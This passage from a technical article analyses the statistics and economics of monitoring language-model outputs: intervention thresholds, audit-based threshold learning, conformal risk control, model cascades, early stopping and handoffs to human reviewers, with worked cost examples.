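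Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. With Qwen-3-8B and the undo intervention, the success rate at all six thresholds tested, from 0.4 to 0.9, was below the 57% the agent achieved alone. At the standard threshold of 0.6 it was 51%, barely better than the 49% from intervening equally often at random steps. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded right away. More detailed feedback did not reliably help either. When the agent's own model explained the suspected problem, Qwen-3-8B did better than with a generic warning but still worse than alone, while MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell to 24.7%.

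Intervening helped slightly on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which the agents usually failed. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The intervention turned about 12% of failing runs into successes and about 56% of successful runs into failures, so the formula predicts a benefit when the failure rate is above 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The pilot's failure rate was above this threshold. On the full set of 202 tasks, the better of the two interventions raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

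Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before any deployment. This is sensible, but such a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If an agent fails 89% of the time, 50 tasks include only five or six successes from which to estimate *δ*.

They also calculated that a perfect monitor, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised success rates on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have raised them by 7 to 11 points, but would have taken twice the computation. When interventions cause more failures than they prevent, the monitor may be more useful for choosing between finished runs.

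### Accept, reject or check

A monitor can leave some decisions to a stronger check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which the monitor can accept a response, reject it, or pass it to a strong check, such as a person or a full set of tests. The paper treats the strong check's verdict as correct.

Let the monitor's score *w* be the probability that the response is right, so that *w* = 1 − *p*, and let the strong check cost 1 unit. If accepting a wrong response costs *a* units and rejecting a right one costs *b*, the expected costs of the three choices are:

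$$\text{accept: } a(1-w) \qquad \text{reject: } b\,w \qquad \text{check: } 1$$

The best policy chooses the lowest cost at each score. As *w* increases, the cost of accepting falls in a straight line, the cost of rejecting rises in a straight line and the cost of checking stays the same. Rejecting is therefore cheapest at low scores and accepting at high scores. Checking is cheapest in between, provided it costs less than the other two choices at the point where their lines cross. The two thresholds are where each line meets the cost of checking:

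$$t_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{b} \qquad t_{\text{high}} = 1 - \frac{1}{a}$$

This is the core of the proof that, with calibrated scores, two thresholds are enough for an optimal policy.

Suppose a check costs $2, accepting a wrong response costs $50, and rejecting a right one costs $10. Then *a* is 25 and *b* is 5, so the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.96.

| Score | Accept | Reject | Check | Best choice |
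|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.10 | $45.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | Reject |
| 0.50 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 | Check |
| 0.90 | $5.00 | $9.00 | $2.00 | Check |
| 0.98 | $1.00 | $9.80 | $2.00 | Accept |

A $12 check would never be worthwhile, because rejecting a response costs at most $10. A single threshold of 0.83 would then separate rejection from acceptance. The calculation assumes that rejecting a wrong response costs nothing. If someone has to redo the work, the operator should add that cost to the rejection line.

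Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for medical decisions in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor withholds treatment when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without further tests when it is above the upper one, and orders a test when it is in between.

Calibrated scores are of little use if they are never high or low enough for the system to accept or reject a response without checking it. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 responses are right and that two monitors are both perfectly calibrated. The first gives every response a score of 0.75, so the system has to check all 1,000, which costs $2,000. The second gives 750 responses a score of 0.98 and the other 250 a score of 0.06, so the system accepts the 750 and rejects the 250 without checking any. It accepts 15 wrong responses, at $50 each, and rejects 15 right ones, at $10 each,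 for a total loss of $900.

### Learning the thresholds through random audits

The two-threshold calculation needs calibrated scores, which an operator may not have. Kiyani and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that adjusts both thresholds while the system runs. The operator sets a limit *α* on the share of wrong responses that the system accepts unchecked, and a limit *β* on the share of right responses that it rejects unchecked. The system checks every response that scores between the thresholds. It also checks a small random sample of the rest, to get information about decisions it would otherwise never verify.

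Whenever the strong check finds a wrong response, the algorithm moves the upper threshold by one of these amounts:

$$\text{score above the threshold: } +\frac{\eta(1-\alpha)}{q} \qquad \text{score at or below it: } -\frac{\eta\,\alpha}{q}$$

Here *η* is a step size and *q* is the probability that the system checks a response with such a score. Suppose that *α* is 0.05, *η* is 0.01 and the system audits 10% of the responses it would otherwise accept. A wrong response from the middle region, where *q* is 1, lowers the upper threshold by 0.0005. A wrong response that an audit finds above the threshold raises it by 0.095. This step is much larger partly because each audited error represents about ten errors above the threshold. These changes balance when 5% of wrong responses score above the threshold. The system adjusts the lower threshold the same way, using right responses.

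Without audits, the strong check would find wrong responses only in the middle region, and each one it found would lower the upper threshold. The system would then accept more and more responses without detecting the resulting errors.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the share of wrong responses accepted stays below *α* + Δ with probability 1 − *ε*, where:

$$\Delta = \frac{1 + 2\eta/q_{\min}}{\eta N} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\varepsilon)}{N q_{\min}}} + \frac{\ln(4/\varepsilon)}{3 N q_{\min}}$$

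*N* is the number of wrong responses so far, and *q*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest audit probability. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the requests, the monitored model or the quality of the monitor. But it is weak at first, with Δ at about 43 percentage points after 1,000 wrong responses and about 3 points after 100,000 (using the settings above and 95% confidence). In the experiments with a 5% limit, the actual error rates were much closer to the target, between 4.3% and 5.4%.

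In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved small Sudoku puzzles one move at a time. DeepSeek-Chat monitored it, and a program that had the solution provided the strong check.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both limits at 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Monitor only | 33.6% | 0 |

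With limits of 1%, the system made 46% fewer strong checks and solved nearly as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. On those, the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks when it checked everything. The monitor's scores were less decisive on these problems, differing from 0.5 by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.47 on easy ones.

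DeepSeek-Chat is a large general model, so these results do not show how well a small monitor would work. The strong checks also had access to the correct answers, which a human reviewer would not have.

### Limiting false alarms with the CRC Monitor

Operators who cannot run strong checks continuously can instead set the threshold in advance, using labelled runs. The CRC Monitor, which Schirmer and colleagues compared with e-valuator, does this with conformal risk control (CRC), a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate under a set limit. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a step's score falls below the threshold, since low scores indicate a problem.

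The operator collects *n* sound runs and counts how many of them, *k*, would cause a false alarm at each possible threshold. The method then selects the highest threshold that satisfies:

$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \text{limit}$$

With 99 sound runs and a limit of 10%, *k* can be at most 9. The operator would therefore take the lowest score from each run and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of these. If a new sound run comes from the same source as the other 99, its lowest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the probability that it falls below the threshold is 10 in 100.

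This guarantee holds on average over the sets of runs the operator might have collected. With 99 independent runs, the threshold's actual false alarm rate would exceed 10% for nearly half of the possible sets and 15% for about 6% of them. A stricter version by Schirmer and colleagues keeps the rate under the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but it generally needs more runs and catches fewer problems. For a 5% limit, the average guarantee requires at least 19 sound runs, while the stricter version at 95% probability requires at least 59.

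The operator can also limit missed problems instead of false alarms, but the false alarm rate may then be high. The standard method works only for error rates that move in one direction as the threshold rises. It cannot directly limit the combined loss from both errors, because raising this threshold increases false alarms but reduces misses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases.

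In one test, a 7-billion-parameter monitor scored each step of solutions to MATH problems. According to DeepLearning.AI's *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a false alarm limit of 20% allowed the CRC Monitor to catch about 80% of wrong solutions by Mistral-7B and 75% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. The results look similar, but Mistral solved only 26% of the problems and Haiku solved 90%. If false alarms reached the limit, the outcomes per 100 problems would be:

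| Monitored model | Wrong solutions caught | Right solutions stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 59 of 74 | 5 of 26 | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 29% |

For Haiku, the monitor would stop more than twice as many correct solutions as wrong ones while staying within its limit. An operator should therefore base the limit on the consequences of errors and interventions instead of choosing a round number.

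The method also cannot make up for poor scores. At the same 20% limit, the CRC Monitor caught 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset with a classifier trained for it, but only 32% of harmful conversations in another with the general-purpose Llama Guard. At a 30% limit, replacing the 7-billion-parameter monitor with Mistral's own token probabilities lowered the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about 50%.

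### When the traffic changes

Conformal risk control requires the labelled runs and the future runs to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This condition fails when users bring new kinds of tasks, as in Gao's test with planted instructions, or when a developer updates the monitored model or the monitor. Collecting more runs of the old kind does not solve the problem.

| Method | Result if its conditions hold | Conditions | Effect of changed traffic |
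|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds calculated from costs | Lowest expected cost | Calibrated scores, and correct costs and repair rates | The thresholds may no longer be the best ones |
| CRC Monitor | False alarm rate within the limit, on average over sets of labelled runs | Labelled runs exchangeable with future ones | The guarantee no longer applies |
| Stricter version | False alarm rate within the limit, with a chosen probability | Independent runs from the same source as future ones | The guarantee no longer applies |
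| Selective Strong Verification | Long-run error rates close to their limits | A reliable strong check, and random audits | The guarantee still applies, but errors can rise until the thresholds adjust |

Interventions can change what the model writes afterwards, so a threshold based on labelled runs without reminders is valid only up to the first reminder. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that are not exchangeable, but an operator still needs some information about how the new runs differ from the labelled ones.

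All four methods control averages, so a problem in one group of cases can go unnoticed. Suppose 90% of sound runs are programming tasks with a 5% false alarm rate, and the other 10% are legal tasks with a 50% rate. The overall rate is 9.5%, which meets a 10% limit even though the monitor interrupts half the sound legal runs. Operators can detect this only by measuring each group separately.

Random audits can also reveal changes that the monitor's scores do not show when the threshold is fixed. If a system accepts 10,000 outputs a day and a person audits 1% of them at $2 each, the audits cost $200 a day. If the error rate among accepted outputs rose from 1% to 5%, the auditor would find about five errors a day instead of one. One day's count could be due to chance, but a week's total of about 35 instead of 7 would be clear evidence that the threshold needs resetting.

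## When a cheap check saves money

A monitor can save money by keeping easy questions from reaching the expensive model, as in a cascade, or by stopping that model's output sooner. Both require paying for checks on every request to avoid a larger expense on some of them, so either can lose money if the checks cost more than they save.

### The break-even point of a cascade

In a cascade, the small model and the monitor run on every request, and the large model runs on the share *e* that the system escalates. The average cost per request is therefore *c*<sub>small</sub> + *c*<sub>monitor</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>large</sub>. This is less than the cost of always calling the large model when:

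$$e < 1 - \frac{c_{\text{small}} + c_{\text{monitor}}}{c_{\text{large}}}$$

Willison (2026) lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. At those prices, a question with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs $0.0006 to answer with Haiku and $0.048 with Fable. A check by Jev, at $0.042 per million tokens, adds less than $0.0001. The cascade is cheaper than using Fable for every question as long as it escalates fewer than 98.6% of them.

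The limit is much lower when the two models are closer in price. GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 and $5 per million tokens, and GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 and $10. A cascade from Terra to Sol costs less than Sol alone only if it escalates fewer than 49.3% of questions. Users whose questions are escalated also wait for both models to answer.

These limits assume that escalated questions are as long as the others, but hard questions often need longer answers. The saving depends on the escalated questions' share of what the large model would cost on all questions. If the cascade from Haiku to Fable escalates a fifth of its questions, and those make up 60% of that cost, it saves about 39% instead of 79%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a router sends 2% of requests to a model 25 times as expensive. If all requests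 are the same length, total cost falls by a factor of 16.9. If the 2% use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, it falls by a factor of only 1.46.

With three or more models, the break-even formula can give the wrong answer for an individual stage. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cascade of models A, B and C that cost 1, 2 and 100 units per request. A's answers pass the check on 10% of requests. B could also answer those requests correctly, but its check would reject the answers. B's answers pass on another 80%, and C handles the rest. A costs half as much as B, so by the break-even formula it is worth running only if it escalates less than 50% of requests, and it escalates 90%. Yet removing A would raise the average cost from 12.8 to 22 units, because C would have to handle the requests that A had settled. An operator therefore has to compare the cost of the whole cascade with and without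 each stage.

### The price of wrong answers

A cascade can look cheap because its monitor accepts bad answers. On escalated questions, the user gets the large model's answer either way, so only the accepted answers can change the error rate. Let Δ be the share of all questions that the cascade gets wrong, minus the share that the large model would get wrong alone. If each extra error costs *L*, the condition becomes:

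$$e < 1 - \frac{c_{\text{small}} + c_{\text{monitor}} + \Delta L}{c_{\text{large}}}$$

Suppose the cascade from Haiku to Fable handles 1,000 questions and accepts 700 of Haiku's answers, of which 20 are wrong. Fable would have got 10 of the same 700 wrong, so the cascade makes 10 extra errors per 1,000 questions, and Δ is 1%. The cascade saves about $0.033 per question before counting the cost of errors. If each extra error costs more than $3.29, the cascade loses money. If each costs $50, the cascade saves money only if it makes fewer than one extra error in about 1,500 questions.

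Δ can also be negative. If two models are each right half the time, independently, and a perfect monitor accepts only the first model's right answers, the cascade is right 75% of the time. But the large model's overall accuracy doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on escalated questions, which are harder than average. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which half the questions are easy and both models answer all of those correctly. The large model answers only 20% of the hard questions correctly, so its overall accuracy is 60%. With a perfect monitor, applying that 60% to the escalated half would give an expected cascade accuracy of 80%, but the true figure is 60%.

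A monitor that cannot rank answers by how likely they are to be right saves little, however well calibrated it is. Suppose the small model is right on 90% of questions, the large one is right on 99%, and the operator wants 98%. If the monitor gives every answer the same score, the system has to escalate 88.9% of questions, chosen at random, to reach the target. If the large model costs 25 times as much as the small one, the system saves about 7% compared with using the large model for every question, even if the monitor is free.

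Checking an answer's format has a similar weakness. When a small model extracts the date, account number and total from an invoice, software can confirm that all three are present and that the date is valid, but an answer with the wrong account number still passes. Elbakoury and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the error rate among accepted answers separately.

When a cascade decides whether to escalate, it has already paid for the small model's answer. It should escalate only if the expected gain exceeds the large model's full price plus the cost of any further check. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and escalating from Terra to Sol raises the chance of one from 90% to 91%. The gain is $0.01 and Sol costs $0.012, so the cascade should keep Terra's answer. A rule based on the $0.006 difference between the two models' prices would escalate and lose money. That rule is correct for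 a router, which chooses before paying for either model, but Elbakoury and colleagues found that it escalates too often in a cascade.

### FrugalGPT and Gatekeeper

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first well-known cascade of commercial language models. It trained DistilBERT, the small encoder described earlier, to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was correct. An optimiser then chose three models out of twelve, their order and the thresholds for accepting their answers. One cascade, which predicted the direction of the gold price from news headlines, called GPT-J first and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it called J1-L, accepted that answer if the score was above 0.37, and sent the remaining headlines to GPT-4. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for every headline and was 1.5% more accurate, partly because the cheaper models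 were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong.

FrugalGPT could match the accuracy of the best single model at 98% lower cost on the headlines, 73% lower on a legal classification task and 59% lower on reading comprehension. These savings are in API fees at March 2023 prices and leave out the cost of the scorer. The researchers did not measure delay. All three tasks have short answers. The scorer needs labelled examples that resemble the questions it will receive.

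Averaging token probabilities can hide one very uncertain token. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues addressed this with a method that learns a rule from quantiles of the token log-probabilities, such as the 5th percentile, so a few uncertain tokens can still trigger escalation.

Google's Gatekeeper changes the small model itself. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, fine-tuned small models with a loss that has two parts:

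$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

The first part raises the probability of the right token where the model already predicts it. The second part evens out the probabilities across all tokens where the model predicts the wrong one. This makes the model's uncertainty a better signal for when to escalate. A low *α* gives more weight to reducing confidence in errors.

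The main test with language models used Gemma 2B as the small model and Gemma 7B as the large one. At every escalation rate, the researchers compared each system's accuracy with that of random escalation and ideal escalation, in which the small model escalates exactly the questions it would get wrong. They then measured how much of the gap between random and ideal escalation each system closed. On two sets of science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), tuning raised this share by factors of 7 and 10. But at a low *α*, the small model answered fewer questions correctly.

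This loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit. Suppose the large model is right on 90% of questions, and tuning lowers the small model's accuracy from 70% to 60% but makes it escalate only questions it gets wrong. If the large model never fails where the small one succeeds, escalating 30% of questions gives 82.5% accuracy. The untuned model would reach 83% with only half of the possible improvement over random escalation. Rabanser and colleagues measured accuracy and the share of questions escalated, but not money or time, so an operator would have to calculate the savings from those two figures.

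### Stopping the expensive model early

If the monitor ends a reasoning trace that would run to 16,384 tokens 36% sooner, which is SOMA's average saving on Qwen3-8B, the model writes 10,486 tokens and saves 5,898. With a check every 256 tokens, Jev runs about 41 times. If it reads 2,048 tokens each time, it reads about 84,000 in total, which costs $0.0035. Dividing this cost by the 5,898 tokens saved shows that the monitor saves money only if the monitored model's output costs more than about $0.60 per million tokens.

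More generally, let *s* be the share of tokens saved, *W* the number of tokens the monitor reads per check, *X* the number of tokens between checks, and *p*<sub>monitor</sub> the monitor's price per token. The monitored model's output price must satisfy:

$$p_{\text{output}} > \frac{1-s}{s} \cdot \frac{W}{X} \cdot p_{\text{monitor}}$$

The length of the trace cancels out when comparing the monitor's cost with the money it saves. The share of the trace saved matters most, because a monitor that saves little still has to run until the end.

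| Tokens saved | Break-even output price per million tokens |
|---:|---:|
| 42% | $0.46 |
| 36% | $0.60 |
| 29% | $0.82 |
| 17% | $1.64 |
| 5% | $6.38 |
| 1% | $33.26 |

SOMA's results include all of these percentages. Qian and colleagues saved 29% on AIME problems, where Qwen3-8B's traces were about as long as the one in the example, so $0.82 is the more realistic figure.

At Fable's output price of $40 per million tokens, the 5,898 saved tokens are worth $0.24, about 67 times the cost of the checks. At Haiku's $0.50, the checks cost more than they save. They probably would for the models in the SOMA experiments too, which have only 8 billion parameters. The results don't include a price for those models, but the PyroDash study, described below, prices the output of a 4-billion-parameter model at $0.08 per million tokens. An operator who runs a small reasoning model would need a much cheaper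 monitor, such as an open-weight model on the same hardware.

The monitor's price matters as much as the monitored model's. If Terra were the monitor, at $1 per million input tokens, the break-even output price in the 36% case would rise to about $14. Terra would cost more than it saved on Sol, even without counting the cost of its verdicts.

### Re-reading, delays and lost caching

SOMA limits its monitor to the most recent text. A monitor for an agent often needs the whole conversation, and if it rereads everything after every turn, the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If each of 50 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the final transcript has 100,000 tokens, but the monitor processes 2.55 million in total. This costs about $0.26 with GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens.

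Caching can reduce this cost, because providers store recently processed input and charge less when the same text is sent again. Luna's cached price is $0.01 per million tokens, so the 50 checks would cost about $0.03 if the provider recognised all the repeated text. The saving disappears if the developer puts text that changes between checks, such as a new question or the current time, at the start of the monitor's input, because caches normally match text from the beginning.

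Pauses can also make the monitored model more expensive to run. Qian and colleagues ran the reasoning models themselves, so they controlled how SOMA paused and resumed them. An operator using a commercial interface might have to send the trace back as new input after each pause. In the example with 41 checks, the model would resume 40 times and process about 210,000 extra input tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same input and output prices as Fable, and a cached price of $0.40 per million tokens. The extra input would cost $1.68 without caching, seven times the value of the tokens saved, or $0.08 with full caching, about a third of that value. The operator can avoid most of this cost by reading the output as it arrives and interrupting the model only when the monitor triggers.

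Pausing for each check also takes time. Deußer and colleagues measured an average of 360 milliseconds per call for Jev, so 41 checks take about 15 seconds. A model that writes 100 tokens per second would need 59 seconds to write the 5,898 tokens it no longer writes, so the answer still arrives about 44 seconds earlier. At 400 tokens per second, writing those tokens would also take about 15 seconds, so the checks save no time.

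Escalating a long agent run to a different model loses the cache, because the new model has to process the transcript from the beginning. Reading a 100,000-token transcript with Astra would cost $0.80 before any output, compared with $0.04 from its cache if Astra had been running from the start.

### Escalating in mid-generation

When an ordinary cascade escalates a question, the large model starts again from the beginning. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that this limits the savings when the small model often fails. Several systems from 2026 instead bring in the large model while the small model is still reasoning, so the large one can build on the work already done.

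Frequent checks can be expensive when the large model does the checking. In SpecReason, an earlier system, the small model writes one reasoning step at a time, and the large model scores each step and rewrites those it rejects. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of SpecReason with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a local machine and DeepSeek-V3.1 through its commercial API. This setup cost 42% more and took 22% longer than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. The checks were also unreliable. In a separate test with QwQ-32B as the large model, QwQ-32B rejected 57% of the small model's steps and 53% of steps from its own solutions.

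TrigReason replaces these checks with three triggers that need no call to the large model:

- **At the start**, the large model writes the first 20 steps, so that the small model begins with a sound plan.
- **When the small model is unusually confident**, the large model rewrites the step. In the main configuration, this happens when more than 85% of the step's tokens have a probability above about 0.95.
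- **When the small model seems stuck**, with words such as "wait" or "hmm" in three steps in a row, the large model writes the next step.

The second trigger escalates when the small model is highly confident, whereas the usual rule escalates when confidence is low. Zhao and colleagues argue that small models fall back on memorised patterns when a step is too hard for them. They report that 94.6% of 93 faulty traces contained a highly confident step, while only 38.1% of all steps were that confident. These figures aren't comparable, because one is a share of traces and the other a share of steps. At that rate, if steps are independent, 99% of ten-step traces would contain at least one highly confident step, whether faulty or not. Better evidence is that accuracy clearly fell when the trigger was switched off. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the link between high confidence and errors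 is not well understood.

In the test with DeepSeek-V3.1, TrigReason cost 73.3% less than SpecReason and took 43.9% less time. Compared with the large model alone, the published figures imply that TrigReason reduced API cost by about 62% and time by about 31%, with accuracy 2.5 points lower. The cost saving is smaller in this comparison because SpecReason was more expensive than the large model. The main experiments used four other pairs of models and measured only accuracy and the share of tokens that the small model generated.

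In *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the small model calls the large model by writing a command that specifies how many tokens the large model should add to the solution. The small model then continues. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to do this through reinforcement learning, with a bonus for solving a problem alone and a penalty for failing alone when help would have led to the right answer. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 49.5%, compared with 54.1% for the large model, Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a helper reached 44.1%.

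Qwen3-8B wrote only 1.07% of the tokens. A router that sent questions to Qwen3-8B at random would have to send it about 60% of them to reach the same accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe the drop from about 60% to 1.07% as a cost reduction of 98.2%, but they compared shares of tokens, not prices.

This comparison omits the text that the large model must read. Suppose the large model adds 21 tokens halfway through a 2,000-token solution. At Astra's prices, those tokens cost less than $0.001, but reading the 1,000 tokens before them costs $0.008. Each further request for help adds more reading. An operator may also have to retrain the small model after upgrading the large one. When Huang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with a larger model that had not been used in training, accuracy fell slightly.

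PyroDash avoids repeated reading by allowing only one escalation per question. The small model starts the solution, and if it writes a special token, the large model receives the question and the partial solution and finishes the job. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PyroDash*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with a reward that includes the price of help:

$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{cost of this solution}}{\text{cost of the large model alone}}$$

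Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *λ* is 0.6 and a right answer costs half as much as the large model would, the reward is 0.7. A higher *λ* makes the small model request help less often. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and total cost, with GLM-5.2 as the large model.

| System | Accuracy | Large-model calls per attempt | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
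| Small model, untrained | 28.4% | 0 | $2.26 |
| Small model after supervised training | 46.3% | 0 | $1.32 |
| PyroDash, *λ* = 0.6 | 54.6% | 0.012 | $1.78 |
| PyroDash, *λ* = 0.1 | 55.3% | 0.058 | $4.71 |
| PyroDash, *λ* = 0.05 | 64.0% | 0.975 | $39.29 |
| Large model alone | 57.7% | 1 | $49.36 |

At *λ* = 0.6, PyroDash cost 96% less than the large model and was 3 points less accurate. But the small model escalated to the large one only about once in 83 attempts, so escalation can explain only a small part of PyroDash's gain over supervised training. Most of the saving comes from the small model becoming good enough to answer without the large one. The few escalations still made up about 44% of the remaining cost.

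At *λ* = 0.05, PyroDash was more accurate than the large model at 80% of the cost. This may be partly because each model was limited to 8,192 tokens. The large model alone used an average of about 6,500 tokens per attempt on the AIME problems, so it probably hit the limit on many of them. Lyu and colleagues did not examine whether the small model called the large model at the points where its own reasoning went wrong.

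### Tokens, money and time

Of these studies, only TrigReason's measured both money and elapsed time, and only with one pair of models.

| System | What the researchers measured | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| FrugalGPT | API fees at 2023 prices | The scorer's cost, and time |
| Gatekeeper | Accuracy and share of questions escalated | Money and time |
| SOMA | Tokens written by the monitored model | The monitor's cost, and time |
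| TrigReason | Share of tokens from the small model; API cost and time in one setup | The cost of running the small model |
| RelayLLM | Share of tokens from the large model | The text it reads, money and time |
| PyroDash | All input and output tokens, converted at list prices | Actual bills, and time |

The percentage saved in output tokens can be much larger than the percentage saved in money. The testing company Artificial Analysis paid $2,407 to run its benchmark on Gemini 4 Argon, according to a breakdown reproduced by Willison. Reasoning accounted for $815, other output for $313, and input and caching for the remaining 53%. A monitor that cut the reasoning by 36% would have lowered this bill by only 12%, before counting the cost of the checks.

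List prices can also be misleading, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have identical prices for short prompts, but at the same nominal reasoning setting, Artificial Analysis put the cost of an average task at about $0.25 for Haiku and $0.10 for Luna. The costs in the break-even formula should come from a sample of the operator's own requests.

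## Handing a case to a person

Human review is usually the most expensive check available to a system, and the hardest to scale up. An operator has to choose which cases a person should review, and send them early enough and with enough information for that person to help.

### Coverage and accuracy

In selective prediction, a system answers the cases it is most confident about and hands off the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Lowering coverage usually raises accuracy on that share, because the system hands off more of the doubtful cases.

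Deußer and colleagues ranked Jev's answers by confidence and measured the accuracy of the top half (50% coverage). The accuracy of the bottom half can be calculated from that figure and the overall accuracy.

| Dataset | All answers | Confident half | Half passed on | Share of errors passed on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SIB-200 (topics, 205 languages) | 81.5% | 98.2% | 64.8% | 95% |
| Banking77 (bank customers' requests) | 79.7% | 96.3% | 63.1% | 91% |
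| ANLI (does one text follow from another?) | 73.9% | 86.9% | 60.9% | 75% |
| Emotion (short messages) | 58.5% | 73.3% | 43.7% | 68% |

Banking77 has 3,076 test messages, so handing over half would give a person 1,538 of them. Jev had already sorted about 970 of these correctly, and the person would have to find the 570 or so it got wrong. About 57 errors would remain in the half that nobody checks. On ANLI, 13% of the unchecked answers would still be wrong, so an operator who needs high accuracy would have to hand over far more than half.

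The system's accuracy also depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer sorted 95% of the Banking77 messages correctly, the system's accuracy would be 95.7%. If the reviewer sorted only 80% correctly, which is possible because some of the 77 categories overlap, it would be about 88%.

### A small model, a large model and a person

Fanconi and van der Schaar, in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, put a person at the end of a cascade. A small model answers first. The system then uses the single-pass design to get a probability that the answer is correct. A regression fitted to 100 labelled answers turns the result into two numbers: a confidence Φ, which is the estimated probability that the answer is right, and an uncertainty Ξ, which is the spread of that estimate. With *S* for the small model and *L* for the large one, the rule is:

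$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{small model's answer} & \text{if } \Phi_S > \phi \text{ and } \Xi_S < \xi_S \\ \text{large model's answer} & \text{if } \Phi_S \le \phi \text{ and } \Xi_L < \xi_L \\ \text{hand over to a person} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule sets no minimum for the large model's confidence. The system returns the large model's answer even if it has only a 40% chance of being right, provided that estimate is precise. A developer who wants such cases to reach a person would have to add a condition.

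The system adjusts the three thresholds *φ*, *ξ<sub>S</sub>* and *ξ<sub>L</sub>* while it runs, to reduce a combined risk:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{unreviewed error}) + \lambda_c \cdot \text{computing cost} + \lambda_a \cdot P(\text{handoff})$$

In the experiments, *λ<sub>a</sub>* was 0.1, so ten handoffs counted as much as one error. The compute for an answer was the model's size in billions of parameters multiplied by the sum of the input tokens and five times the output tokens, and its weight, *λ<sub>c</sub>*, was 0.00001. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads 250 tokens and writes 200 therefore adds 8 × 1,250 × 0.00001 = 0.1 to the risk, as much as a handoff. Real experts cost far more than one call to a model of that size, so the results are of little use for deciding how often a real system should call them.

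Fanconi and van der Schaar ran a simulation on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, using Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and an answer key in place of the expert. On two sets of school science questions and one set of medical questions, the cascade accumulated less risk than either model alone, even though each single model could also hand questions to the expert. The result was unclear on the other medical set, MedQA.

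The cascade's cost-effectiveness depended heavily on which model checked the small model's answers. When the small model checked its own answers, the cascade was no more cost-effective than choosing between the two models at random. With the large model as the checker, the cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit of extra cost than random choice on the easier science questions and 38% more on the harder ones, but its advantage on the medical questions was close to zero.

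A system that learns only from the cases it hands over can miss errors in the rest. Kiyani and colleagues prevent this with random audits. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a lower bound on accuracy in place of the average, so that a few lucky reviews do not end the reviewing. With 50,000 cases planned, the bound is still near zero after two reviews that both find the output correct, so the system keeps asking for more. It rises to 88% if the first 100 reviews all find the output correct.

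### Would this person do better?

Selective prediction is based only on how likely the model is to be wrong, while learning to defer also takes into account how likely the person is to be wrong on the same case. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) explains that *rejection learning*, the older approach, leaves out the person's likelihood of error. In one of the paper's tests, on records of criminal defendants, a model that had learned to defer was more accurate at every deferral rate than one trained by rejection learning.

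Suppose half of all scans are type A and half are type B, and a radiologist has time for half of the total.

| | Model | Radiologist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Type A | 70% | 60% |
| Type B | 90% | 99% |

Selective prediction would hand type A cases to a person, since the model is less accurate on them. Combined accuracy would then be 75%, below the 80% the model achieves alone. Handing over type B cases instead gives 84.5%.

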